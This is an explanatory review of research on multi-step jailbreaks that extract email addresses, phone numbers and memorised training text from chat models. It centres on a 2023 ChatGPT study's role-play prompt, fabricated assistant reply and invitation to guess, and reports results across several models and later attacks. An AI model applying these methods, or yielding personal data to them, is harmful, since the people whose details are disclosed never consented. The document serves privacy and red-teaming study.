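# Multi-step jailbreaking attacks on large language models and their implications for user privacy

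## What does a reader need to know about chat models, refusals and personal data?

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that makes an AI chat model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) showed that a three-message jailbreak could make OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, give out real people's email addresses. Researchers have since tested most leading models with attacks spread over many exchanges.

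Jailbreaks are best known as a way to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, but they can also target personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The harm then falls on the person the data is about, called the data subject, who is often not in the conversation and may never have used the chatbot that gives out their address. Users, the people who talk to the chatbot, can also have their own messages and files leaked. Many technical papers write "personally identifiable information", or PII, where this text uses "personal data".

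### How developers build a chat model

Behind a chatbot is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The pieces are called tokens and are words or parts of words. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is the product of the successive predictions:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of filling in the missing word in a sentence about which way a woman turned instead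 of left. Early in training the model picks the word almost at random, but after millions of sentences it mostly gets such words right.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model would get the best possible training score by memorizing which token follows every passage, because training rewards high probability on the training text. In practice there is far too much text to memorize it all, and large models on average predict new text about as well as text they trained on. But they do memorize some passages, which the average doesn't show.

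Some of those passages are about people. OpenAI says in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its datasets contain trillions of tokens and may include some personal information. It also says that it filters out sites that aggregate personal details and removes duplicate content to reduce the risk that a model repeats its training data.

A pretrained model only continues text. If a document breaks off after a name and the word "email", the model will supply something that looks like an email address. Developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on people's judgements of its replies. One part of post-training, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests, including requests for private details. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*,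 OpenAI describes training its models to decline requests for a real person's address or contact information.

Refusal training changes which reply a model is most likely to give. It adjusts the same weights a little further, so that a request for a stranger's phone number leads to an apology instead of a number. No step in it finds and removes what the model learned about the stranger. The clearest evidence comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which reports that $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT recovered more than 10,000 distinct pieces of training text word for word, including passages from novels and an entire abstract from a *Nature* publication. Over 93% of the pieces turned up only once, which suggests that spending more would have recovered many more.

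ChatGPT's weights are enough to regenerate some passages of its training data exactly. OpenAI says its models do not retain copies of their training data, which is fair in the sense that they contain no stored documents. But its comparison of ChatGPT to a teacher who explains ideas without reproducing the originals goes too far.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as one long document, in which software has labelled each message with a role. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, has five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's replies, and tool messages contain the output of other programs, such as a web search.

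A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation. The model retains nothing between turns, so the application sends the history again each time and the model processes it from the beginning. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its programming interface as independent and stateless. Even when OpenAI's servers store the history for a programmer, the company bills all the earlier tokens as input again at every turn. The context window is the upper limit on length, and ChatGPT drops parts of conversations that exceed it.

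Since every prediction depends on all the text before it, a sentence in the first message can still affect the tenth reply. A user can therefore write messages that make the model more likely to comply with a request made several turns later.

A programmer who sends the list of messages can also invent part of the history by writing messages in the assistant's name. Anthropic states in *Using the Messages API* that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, its model, and OpenAI allows the same. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT included an invented assistant message, so its "steps" reached the model together in a single request. A multi-turn attack in the strict sense involves at least two real exchanges, in which the model produces its own replies.

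Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an attacker should gain nothing by inventing an assistant reply. Assistant messages have no authority, and a model that followed the document would not let its own earlier messages change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match the document. Anthropic has restricted what programmers can edit. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with a half-written assistant reply for the model to continue. The interface to the newest ones also returns an error by default if a programmer has changed the messages that precede a block of the model's recorded reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic says this check is meant to stop others from copying its models' abilities, so any protection against jailbreaks is a side effect.

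### Memorisation, extraction and association

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular content from its training data, and extraction is getting the model to output it. Carlini and colleagues put this formally. A string *s* of *N* tokens is extractable from a model *f* if there is some preceding text *c* after which *s* is the most probable continuation of that length:

$$s \leftarrow \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f(s'\mid c)$$

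They then ask how many training documents contain the string. This matters because it is more worrying when a model can recite a phone number from one web page than when it can spell a common word found in countless documents.

Their experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text and had no refusal training. The team generated a large amount of text in three ways and ranked it by six measures meant to identify recited training data. One measure compared the probability GPT-2 gave a text with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict is probably text the model has seen before. The team took 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations of generation method and measure, searched for them on the web, and had GPT-2's creators check them against the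 training data.

Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised. Among these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The team had picked the candidates because they looked suspicious, so the rate of one in three doesn't measure how often GPT-2 reproduced memorised text in ordinary use. The team did not target anyone in particular.

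Larger models memorised more. One training document repeated the same web links many times, and the full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version, prompted in the same way, reproduced none. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". So if one prompt fails to extract data, the model may still have memorised it.

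An attacker who wants a specific person's address usually knows the person's name but doesn't have the training text. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to clearly distinguish memorising an address from associating it with its owner. In the paper's terms, a model has memorised an address if it can produce it when given the words that preceded it in the training data. A model can associate the address with its owner if it can produce it from a prompt that the attacker wrote without seeing the training data, usually one containing the owner's name.

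Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 2.7 billion weights that also had no refusal training. Its training data included the Enron corpus, a public collection of more than 600,000 emails from the company's employees. They left out addresses at Enron itself because nearly all consist of first name, dot, last name, and a model could get them right by following that pattern. That left 3,238 pairs of names and addresses. The largest model's results were as follows.

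| What the attacker supplied | Correct addresses |
|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training text | 285 (8.80%) |
| The name, laid out like the header of a forwarded email | 40 (1.24%) |
| The name, in any of three shorter templates | at most 1 (0.03%) |
| The name, the email domain and five example addresses from that domain | 1,200 (37.06%) |
| The same information, given to a simple guessing rule with no model | 1,517 (46.85%) |

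An attacker who knows the domain can guess many addresses from the name. The simple rule in the row beneath the 37% got just under half of them right, which is better than the model did, so the 37% is less alarming than it looks. Some of the 40 hits behind the 1.24% did come from training, because the same template scored only 0.19% on a comparison set of addresses that were not in the training data. But that template was laid out like an email header, and a shorter version of it got no hits. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was continuing a familiar string of text and had hardly linked names to addresses.

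Huang and colleagues concluded that language models leak personal data but that the risk to any chosen individual was low. They also argued, with good reason, that the 8.80% figure is less worrying than it seems, because someone who has the public text leading up to an address can simply read the address that follows. That argument is weaker when the page is no longer online, and Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced material its owners had since removed from the web. Huang and colleagues also warned that larger models might recover more personal data than GPT-Neo.

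Later work keeps the distinction. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks partly by whether the attacker has the true preceding text or only a name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbatim from associative memorisation, and adds a category for data that appears after a generic request naming nobody.

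When a prompt failed to get an address from GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, either the model lacked the information or the prompt wasn't worded in a way that would retrieve it. A chat model may also refuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have produced the address.

### Where personal data can sit

The extraction studies concern data in the model's weights. The people exposed are the data subjects, most of whom have no way of knowing what the model learned about them.

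A chatbot with a search engine can also look people up when asked. Li and colleagues tested one such system, Microsoft's New Bing, alongside ChatGPT. Here too, the data subject is the one exposed. The information is already public, but the chatbot finds and assembles details that someone would otherwise have to collect by hand. A researcher can't infer what is in the model's weights from a correct address given by such a system.

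The last source of personal data is what people give the model: the conversation itself, uploaded files, connected accounts, and the memories that some chatbots store between sessions. This mainly exposes the user, although an inbox also contains other people's data. Under the *Model Spec*, models should err on the side of confidentiality when nobody has marked such content as private or shareable. OpenAI also gives users some control through ChatGPT's memory settings and a temporary chat mode that creates no memories.

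OpenAI says it trains its models partly on information from users, who can opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used this way. If they don't, what they type may affect the weights of a later model.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple rule, and the rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success.

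In most jailbreak tests, the goal is to make the model comply with a forbidden request. A test involving personal data must also check whether the answer is correct, because a language model can always produce something that looks like an email address. When Li and colleagues used their multi-step prompt to ask ChatGPT for the addresses of 100 people who appear infrequently in the Enron emails, they got an address for 97 of them, but none was correct. The success rate for this test is therefore 97% if it measures broken refusals and zero if it measures disclosure of real addresses.

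A language model can harm someone by giving a false answer about them, but this is a different harm from disclosing their real information. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had generated a news article about a real 2013 murder that named one of the victims of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Researchers need to know the correct answers to distinguish false answers from disclosures. This is one reason why many studies use the Enron emails, and why Li and colleagues also collected contact details that professors had published on their universities' web pages.

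## How did the 2023 attack get email addresses out of ChatGPT?

The early extraction studies used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which had not been trained to refuse requests, so they did not show how ChatGPT would respond to the same requests. Li and colleagues ran their test in March 2023, released the paper in April and published it in December in *Findings of EMNLP*, a language-processing venue. Jie Huang, a member of the team, had led the GPT-Neo study a year earlier.

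The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, through OpenAI's API. The attacker could see only the text of the replies, not the model's probabilities or the training text that surrounded an address, and gave the model no sample addresses to imitate.

### Whose details they asked for

Li and colleagues could not inspect ChatGPT's training data, so they used the Enron emails, which were probably in it because several popular websites host them. They chose 100 people who appear often in the emails and have an enron.com address, then removed 12 invalid entries, leaving 88. They also chose 100 people who appear rarely and have addresses at other domains, and 300 phone numbers from the text of the emails.

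The other targets were 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers of computer science professors, ten from each university, taken from university websites. Li and colleagues treat the professors as the more realistic case. That seems right, since an attacker is more likely to want a current professor's address than one from a company that collapsed in 2001.

### Three ways of asking

In the first condition, the direct prompt, Li and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT for a named person's email address or phone number. Besides the name, they gave one hint, a "domain", which is their word for things like an employer's name or the part of an email address after the @ sign.

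The second condition was a role-play jailbreak. The team copied a prompt from Reddit that asks ChatGPT to act as a version of itself without the usual restrictions. They sent it to ChatGPT, then sent back both the prompt and ChatGPT's actual reply with the direct question added at the end. In Li and colleagues' tests, this prompt produced no hate speech but sometimes produced dangerous advice, such as to hack a university's database.

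The third condition was the multi-step jailbreaking prompt, or MJP. It has three messages:

1. The user's message contains the same role-play prompt.
2. An assistant message, which the researchers wrote themselves, accepts the role.
3. A second user message asks the direct question and invites the model to guess if it doesn't know the answer or has ethical objections to giving it.

Li and colleagues give a reason for each step. The role-play sets up a character who is supposedly exempt from the usual rules. They point out that this is hard to train away, because developers also want models to follow instructions, and a request to play a role is an instruction. They noticed that ChatGPT sometimes still refused after the role-play prompt, and the invented acceptance is meant to prevent this. The attacker writes that reply in the MJP, whereas in the second condition ChatGPT writes it, and a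 refusal or hedged agreement could affect its next answer.

Asking the model to guess an address makes its answer look less like a disclosure. The guess still comes from the probabilities the model learned in training, so some guesses will be real addresses.

Li and colleagues say chain-of-thought prompting inspired the design. In that technique, a user improves a model's reasoning by asking it to work through a problem in intermediate steps. The analogy is loose because the model normally writes those steps itself, while in this attack the researchers wrote the crucial one for it.

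The experiment doesn't show which step matters most. Compared with the role-play jailbreak, the multi-step jailbreaking prompt (MJP) replaces ChatGPT's real reply with an invented one and also invites it to guess. Li and colleagues did not test either change alone.

### Results for the 88 frequent Enron addresses

The team asked ChatGPT for each person's email address and used a simple pattern-matching program to pick out the first address in the reply. They called an answer "parsed" if the program found an address and "correct" if it was the right one. Accuracy is the share of all 88 people for whom the answer was correct.

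ChatGPT's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a different address each time. Li and colleagues therefore also collected five replies per person and reported Hit@5, the share of people for whom at least one reply was correct.

| Condition | Parsed | Correct | Accuracy | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 7.95% |
| Role-play jailbreak | 46 | 26 | 29.55% | 61.36% |
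| MJP | 85 | 37 | 42.04% | 79.55% |
| MJP with multiple choice | 83 | 51 | 57.95% | 78.41% |
| MJP with majority vote | 83 | 52 | 59.09% | 78.41% |

Plain questions, with no jailbreak, produced the right address for seven of the 88 people within five tries (a Hit@5 of 7.95%). This result, in the first row of Li and colleagues' own results, contradicts their statement that "previous attacks cannot extract any personal information from ChatGPT". If every reply had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 1.6%, and a single round of 88 questions would produce one or two correct addresses on average. Getting none in the first round is therefore unsurprising. Refusal training made disclosure rare, but someone who kept asking the same question could still occasionally get an address.

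The MJP nearly eliminated refusals. ChatGPT gave an address for 85 people, up from 46 with the role-play jailbreak, but the number of correct addresses rose only from 26 to 37. The share of addresses that were correct therefore fell from 57% to 44%, as one would expect from a prompt that asks for guesses.

The MJP's relative advantage over the role-play jailbreak shrinks with five tries, because repetition makes up for some of the weaker prompt's refusals. The MJP got 42% more correct addresses from single replies, but a correct address appeared among the five replies for only 30% more people (70 against 54). The absolute gap grew from 11 people to 16. The five-try comparison is also better evidence that the MJP is stronger, since a difference of 11 in a group of 88 could easily be partly luck.

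### Choosing among five answers

Hit@5 overstates what an attacker learns, because the attacker gets up to five candidate addresses and can't tell which is right. A spammer, though, could write to all of them. Li and colleagues tried two ways of choosing one answer.

With multiple choice, the researchers listed the different addresses from the five replies and asked ChatGPT to choose the correct one. If its answer included several, they took the first. With majority vote, which needs no further question to ChatGPT, they took the most frequent address and broke ties at random.

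Multiple choice and majority vote worked about equally well, giving 51 and 52 correct addresses, compared with 37 from a single reply. The gains were 16 and 17 percentage points, more than the 10% that Li and colleagues mention in their text. The right address was among the five replies for 69 people, and each method picked it out in about three-quarters of those cases.

Majority vote helps because each reply is sampled at random. If the right address is the model's most probable answer but has, say, a 40% chance of appearing in any one reply, a single reply will usually miss it, while the most common answer among five will more often be correct. Voting would improve accuracy whether ChatGPT had memorised the addresses or was generating them from a familiar pattern, which most of them follow. The improvement therefore doesn't confirm memorisation, as Li and colleagues claim it does.

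The highest figure, 52 of 88, is twice the role-play jailbreak's 26, but part of that gap may come from majority vote, which the team never applied to the role-play jailbreak. Voting might have raised that jailbreak's score considerably too, since its five replies included a correct address for 54 people. Only the comparison of 37 with 26, both without voting, isolates the effect of the MJP's extra steps.

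### Everyone else

The attack did far worse on the other targets. The table below compares the role-play jailbreak and the MJP across all five datasets, using a single reply to each prompt.

| Data | Role-play jailbreak: parsed | Role-play jailbreak: correct | MJP: parsed | MJP: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent Enron emails (88) | 46 | 26 | 85 | 37 |
| Infrequent Enron emails (100) | 50 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
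| Professors' emails (50) | 10 | 2 | 48 | 2 |
| Enron phone numbers (300) | 77 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Professors' phone numbers (50) | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Altogether the MJP produced 165 more answers than the role-play jailbreak and 11 more correct ones, all of them for frequent Enron addresses.

For the 100 people who appear rarely in the Enron emails, even five tries did not produce a correct address in any condition (Hit@5 was zero). With a sample of 100, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

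The results for professors are the most informative because professors most resemble a real attacker's targets. The role-play jailbreak got ChatGPT to give addresses for 10 of the 50 professors and the MJP for 48, but only two were correct in each case. Multiple choice and majority vote did not improve on that, and Hit@5 was 14%, or seven professors, for both prompts. So the MJP was no better than the role-play jailbreak at obtaining professors' real addresses, and it returned many more false ones. Li and colleagues say their tables verify that the MJP leads to more correct answers than the role-play jailbreak, but that is true only of the frequent Enron addresses. The 4% success rate for professors is very uncertain, since two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

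ChatGPT gave no complete phone number correctly, so Li and colleagues also counted answers that shared a run of at least six digits with the real number. The matching part of these ten-digit US numbers was usually the area code and the next three digits, which people in the same office may share. Over five tries, the MJP produced fewer partial matches than the role-play jailbreak for the Enron numbers (13 against 32) but more for the professors' numbers (16 against two). ChatGPT gave phone numbers much less often than email addresses, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may have treated phone numbers as more sensitive.

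They considered any correct answer serious, however low the rate, which is a reasonable position for a data subject to take. Later researchers have also counted parsed and correct answers separately. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) first collect every string formatted as an email address or phone number, then verify which ones occur in both the Enron emails and the models' training data.

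### Whole emails

Li and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to reproduce 50 emails written by one Enron sender. They supplied the sender's and receiver's addresses, the date, the subject line and the message's unique ID number. The results were poor in all three conditions. After the MJP, the output contained about 12% of the words in the original emails, and the figure for the direct prompt was almost as high. Unrelated emails share many common words, so this overlap is weak evidence of recall. Only 0.14% of the four-word sequences in the MJP's output matched the original.

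Leaving out the ID number slightly improved the word overlap, to about 13%. If ChatGPT had stored the emails as records with their ID numbers, the ID number should have been the most useful clue.

ChatGPT did reproduce a few emails almost exactly. It repeated one long message, about where a group should hold its business meetings, word for word. In a short message proposing a meeting on Tuesday or Thursday, it added a time of day that wasn't in the original but got the rest right. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude from the long message that ChatGPT's training data included the Enron emails. But that message is little evidence of whether the model could connect a given name with an address, which the main experiment measured.

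### Three small open models

The team repeated part of the experiment on three publicly downloadable models, each with about 7 billion weights. This time they took only the model's most probable answer to each question. Direct prompts produced no addresses for the 88 frequent Enron names on any of the three models.

| Model | Parsed after the MJP | Correct after the MJP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 28 | 8 |
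| Vicuna-7b | 59 | 3 |
| Guanaco-7b | 3 | 0 |

Each model also gave the correct email address for one of the 50 professors, and none gave a correct phone number. Li and colleagues conclude that the MJP "can be applicable to a majority of the current LLMs", which is a lot to infer from three small models. They did not report results for the role-play jailbreak on these models, so the results don't show whether the extra steps made any difference.

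A later study suggests that jailbreaks do little to help extraction when the model is given text to continue instead of a question. Li, Hong and colleagues (2024), a different team, also tested Llama-2-7b-chat on Enron addresses in *LLM-PBE*, a toolkit for testing the privacy of language models. They gave the model the text that came before each address. It completed 3.79% of the addresses correctly without a jailbreak, 3.90% with one jailbreak prompt and 3.57% with a different one. On the largest Llama-2 model, both jailbreaks lowered the rate.

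The toolkit's developers explain that most jailbreaks disguise a dangerous request, but a fragment of an old email doesn't look dangerous. In the 2023 experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat gave no Enron addresses when the team asked for them directly, so there was resistance for a jailbreak to overcome.

### An invented dialogue is not a conversation

The MJP would not count as a multi-turn jailbreak under the definition in *SoK*, a systematisation of such attacks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), because it reaches the model in a single request. Their definition requires at least two real exchanges or several coordinated sessions, and explicitly excludes single prompts that contain fabricated dialogue.

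The role-play jailbreak fits that definition better than the MJP does, because it involved two real exchanges with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues sent the role-play prompt, got a reply and then asked their question.

In a real conversation, the attacker can read each reply and adapt after a refusal, but the model can also refuse at every turn. The MJP uses an invented reply instead, so the model can't refuse at that turn and the attacker can't adapt to its response. The MJP results therefore don't show how well an adaptive conversation would work. The MJP also requires access to the programming interface, while anyone can hold a real conversation on the ChatGPT website.

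Later work provides good evidence that an invented reply can be enough by itself. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested an attack that uses little else, with no role-play prompt or invitation to guess. The attacker adds an assistant message that appears to offer help with a forbidden topic, then accepts the offer. The researchers tried this on 18 models with 11 harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware, allowing up to five attempts at each, and checked the outputs by hand. Sixteen of the models produced forbidden content for at least one task.

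They trace the problem to services that trust a conversation history supplied entirely by the customer's software. None of their tasks involved personal data, and the only two models that resisted completely were from the Llama-2 family. But in the 2023 test, Llama-2-7b-chat had given out more correct addresses than either of the other small models. Perhaps the role-play or the invitation to guess drew out the addresses, or perhaps the model's refusals were weaker for an email address than for a bomb recipe.

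### What happened with later models

Researchers can no longer repeat the original test on the same model through OpenAI's public interface. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo on September 13, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. It scheduled the last general-purpose versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on October 23, 2026.

Evidence about the attack's effect on later models is indirect. *LLM-PBE* compared the March, June and November 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, using its own extraction and jailbreak prompts instead of the MJP. Both attacks became less successful with newer versions, but the improvement slowed, and *LLM-PBE* still considered the risk high. Its jailbreak score counts replies that do not refuse, so it doesn't measure how many real addresses a jailbreak would have produced. In a separate extraction test, the November version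 completed 3.39% of Enron addresses correctly when given the preceding text, while Anthropic's Claude 2.1 completed 0.42%.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of OpenAI's models, found that the newer GPT-4 gave correct Enron addresses more often than GPT-3.5 for most wordings of the request. When the wording did not reveal the email domain, fewer than 1% of the answers were correct. This fits the 2023 attack, which succeeded with enron.com addresses and failed with others, although Li and colleagues' questions did include a domain.

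Few researchers have studied the privacy side of jailbreaking, as Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PrivacyEvalClaw*, citing the 2023 attack as one of the exceptions. Their own test is much larger, with 55 jailbreak strategies, 50 people from the Enron emails and 70 kinds of personal detail. They collected 125,000 responses from five models.

But as far as they know, the Enron emails do not contain the details they asked for, so they had no correct answers from that source to compare with the responses. They study whether a response discloses the requested detail, which is closer to Li and colleagues' parsed count than to the correct count. Even this was hard to automate. On a hand-labelled sample, the majority verdict of 12 safety-classifier models agreed with the human labels only 51% of the time.

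## Did the model remember the data or guess it?

Li and colleagues got the right email address from ChatGPT for 52 of 88 Enron employees, using the multi-step jailbreaking prompt and a majority vote. ChatGPT may have memorised those addresses in training. It may also have guessed them from each person's name and employer, because many companies build addresses by a rule such as first name, dot, last name.

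The difference matters to the people concerned because a model that remembered the data may also give out details that nobody could work out from a name. If the model guessed, the attacker could have worked out the same information by hand in a few minutes.

Li and colleagues concede in their limitations section that success with addresses that follow a pattern "does not necessarily imply that LLMs memorize these sensitive records". They also say they can't confirm that the details they asked for were in ChatGPT's training data. Both admissions are in tension with their first main finding, that ChatGPT memorises certain personal information, because the Enron addresses are their chief evidence for it.

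### A program with no memory

A firm might have 200 employees, 150 of whom have email addresses in the form firstname.lastname. The other 50 have different addresses, perhaps because two people share a name or someone goes by a nickname. A short program given the firm's domain and the employees' names could apply that format to everyone and get 150 addresses right, or 75%, without having stored any of them.

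A score of 75% on the same list is therefore no evidence that a language model remembered the data. If it scores 80%, at least ten of its correct answers are for people who don't follow the rule, and those ten are evidence that it did remember.

Let *r* be the share of staff who follow the rule and *m* the share whose addresses the model remembers. Suppose the model applies the rule whenever it doesn't remember, and is as likely to remember regular addresses as irregular ones. Its expected score *S* is then

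$$S = m + (1-m)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{S-r}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.75 and *S* is 0.80, *m* is 0.2. The model then remembers the addresses of a fifth of the staff, although it beats the program by only five percentage points. So a regular address format can hide real memory, as well as make correct guesses look like memory.

We can't do this calculation with the 2023 results. Li and colleagues say that the frequent Enron addresses mostly follow a pattern, but they don't say how many of the 88 break it or whether ChatGPT got any of those right. If these 88 addresses are as regular as the enron.com addresses that Huang and colleagues left out of their test, a program that guessed from the name and employer alone would have beaten ChatGPT's best score of 59%, and probably the 80% it reached with five tries.

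ChatGPT's failure with the 100 people who appear rarely in the Enron emails is consistent with both memory and guessing. Their names occur less often than those of the 88, which would make their addresses harder to remember. Their addresses are also at other domains and less regular, which would make them harder to guess. Comparing frequent and rare names within enron.com would have separated the two explanations.

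A correct phone number would be much better evidence of memory than a correct email address, because a person's name doesn't help to predict it. ChatGPT gave no correct phone numbers, and the digits it did get right were mostly ones that depend on an office's location. The two correct email addresses for professors are also weak evidence, because universities also follow rules when they assign addresses, and the researchers' question included a hint about the institution.

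### How much the small samples can show

The upper limit of about 3% for the people who appear rarely in the Enron emails comes from the attack's 100 failures in 100 attempts. If the attack worked on a share *p* of these people, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 100. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 1% for the Enron phone numbers, with no successes in 300, and about 6% for the professors' phone numbers, with none in 50.

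The range for the professors, roughly 0.5% to 14%, works in a similar way. Two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the professors came from only five universities, and colleagues at the same university tend to have addresses in the same format.

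These ranges overlap, so the single-reply results give no good reason to think professors were more exposed than people who appear rarely in the Enron emails. A true rate of 2% would fit both groups. But with five tries, ChatGPT produced the right address for seven of the 50 professors and none of the 100 rare Enron names. If those seven successes had fallen at random among the 150 people, the chance of all seven being professors would be about one in 3,000. Professors' details may have appeared on more web pages, or their addresses may have been easier to guess.

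A 3% rate would also matter a lot to anyone collecting addresses in bulk, since it would yield 30,000 correct addresses from a million names.

### Text too long to guess

The best evidence of memory in the 2023 experiment is the roughly 140-word Enron email that ChatGPT reproduced word for word. Even if a guesser had a 50% chance of getting each word right, which is generous, the chance of getting them all right would be less than one in 10<sup>41</sup>.

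Li and colleagues' appendix includes another email, a short business message, which ChatGPT reproduced but left out the one sentence that gave a colleague's phone number. It may not have remembered the number, or its refusal training may have made that sentence less likely. The example doesn't establish which, but it shows that a model can remember the text around a personal detail and still not produce the detail.

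Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, looked for long memorised passages in four commercial models. In August and September 2025 they gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. They went on only if an unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the book's next passage. They then kept asking for more until the model refused, wrote an ending or used up the budget.

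Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a known jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies with one. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the settings that worked best for each model.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
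| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Guessing can't explain the score, because the score counts only long stretches of nearly identical text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue, so its 4% may reflect refusal more than a lack of memory. When the team's 90-day notice to the companies ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems.

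The results show that commercial chat models in 2025 still held long passages of training text that they refused to reproduce when asked directly. They are much weaker evidence that the models memorised private individuals' details. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily, and even so most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A famous novel appears on the web in many copies and extracts, while a private person's address may be on only one page. Repetition greatly affected what GPT-2 memorised, and it probably matters here too.

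### A test set with fewer clues

Researchers can make guessing harder by removing the clues that help the model guess. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues examined the Enron test set that Huang and colleagues released and many later studies reused. It lists 3,333 people outside Enron, but they share only 404 email domains, and the 30 most common domains cover almost 45% of the people. A researcher who shows the model a few example contacts from this set will therefore often reveal the domain of the person being asked about. Nakka and colleagues call guessing the rest of the address "almost a trivial task" once the domain is known.

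They rebuilt the set with one person per domain, which left 404 people. They dropped 32 whose names were too short or unclear, such as a single letter or only a first name. Of the remaining 372, they set aside 64 as people whose details the attacker already knows and tested the attacks on the other 308. Because each person had a different domain, no domain in the attacker's examples could match a target's.

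Nakka and colleagues tested GPT-J and Pythia, two open models with six to seven billion weights each. The developers had trained both on the Pile, a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. Nakka and colleagues first looked for the best result from one query per person, then counted how many people's addresses appeared at least once over hundreds of queries. They changed the wording or examples in the queries, or sampled several outputs from the same prompt.

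| What the attacker supplied | Queries per person | GPT-J: best single query | GPT-J: all queries | Pythia: best single query | Pythia: all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training text before the address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 13.6% | 35.7% |
| The name only | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| The name and other people's names and addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| The name and training text about another person | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 28.5% |

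Repeated querying raised the name-only result more than fivefold on GPT-J and almost fourfold on Pythia. Nakka and colleagues conclude that tests with one query per person seriously underestimate leakage. This is right about what the models can produce, but an attacker who sends 256 queries also gets a long list of candidate addresses. They acknowledge this and suggest that the attacker could rank the candidates by the probability the model assigns them or check them by hand.

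The 14% for GPT-J, or about 43 of the 308 people, is still fairly good evidence that the model remembered the addresses. The attacker supplied no domain, and each domain in the set belongs to only one person, so a program that placed every name at the same popular email provider could be right at most once. Some lucky guesses are possible with 256 tries, though, and running the same queries on people who were never in the training data would show how many.

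Phone numbers were again much harder to extract. Given only a name, GPT-J produced the right number for two of 436 people (0.5%) in 256 queries. Given the training text before the number, it succeeded for 11.7%. So GPT-J had memorised some phone numbers but could hardly connect them with their owners' names. Huang and colleagues found the same gap for email addresses in GPT-Neo.

The team also replaced the example contacts with invented people. The results stayed close to the originals when the invented people had addresses at real domains from the Enron emails, but dropped when the domains were invented too. Invented people provide no facts about a target, so the examples must help by bringing the output closer to the right kind of text.

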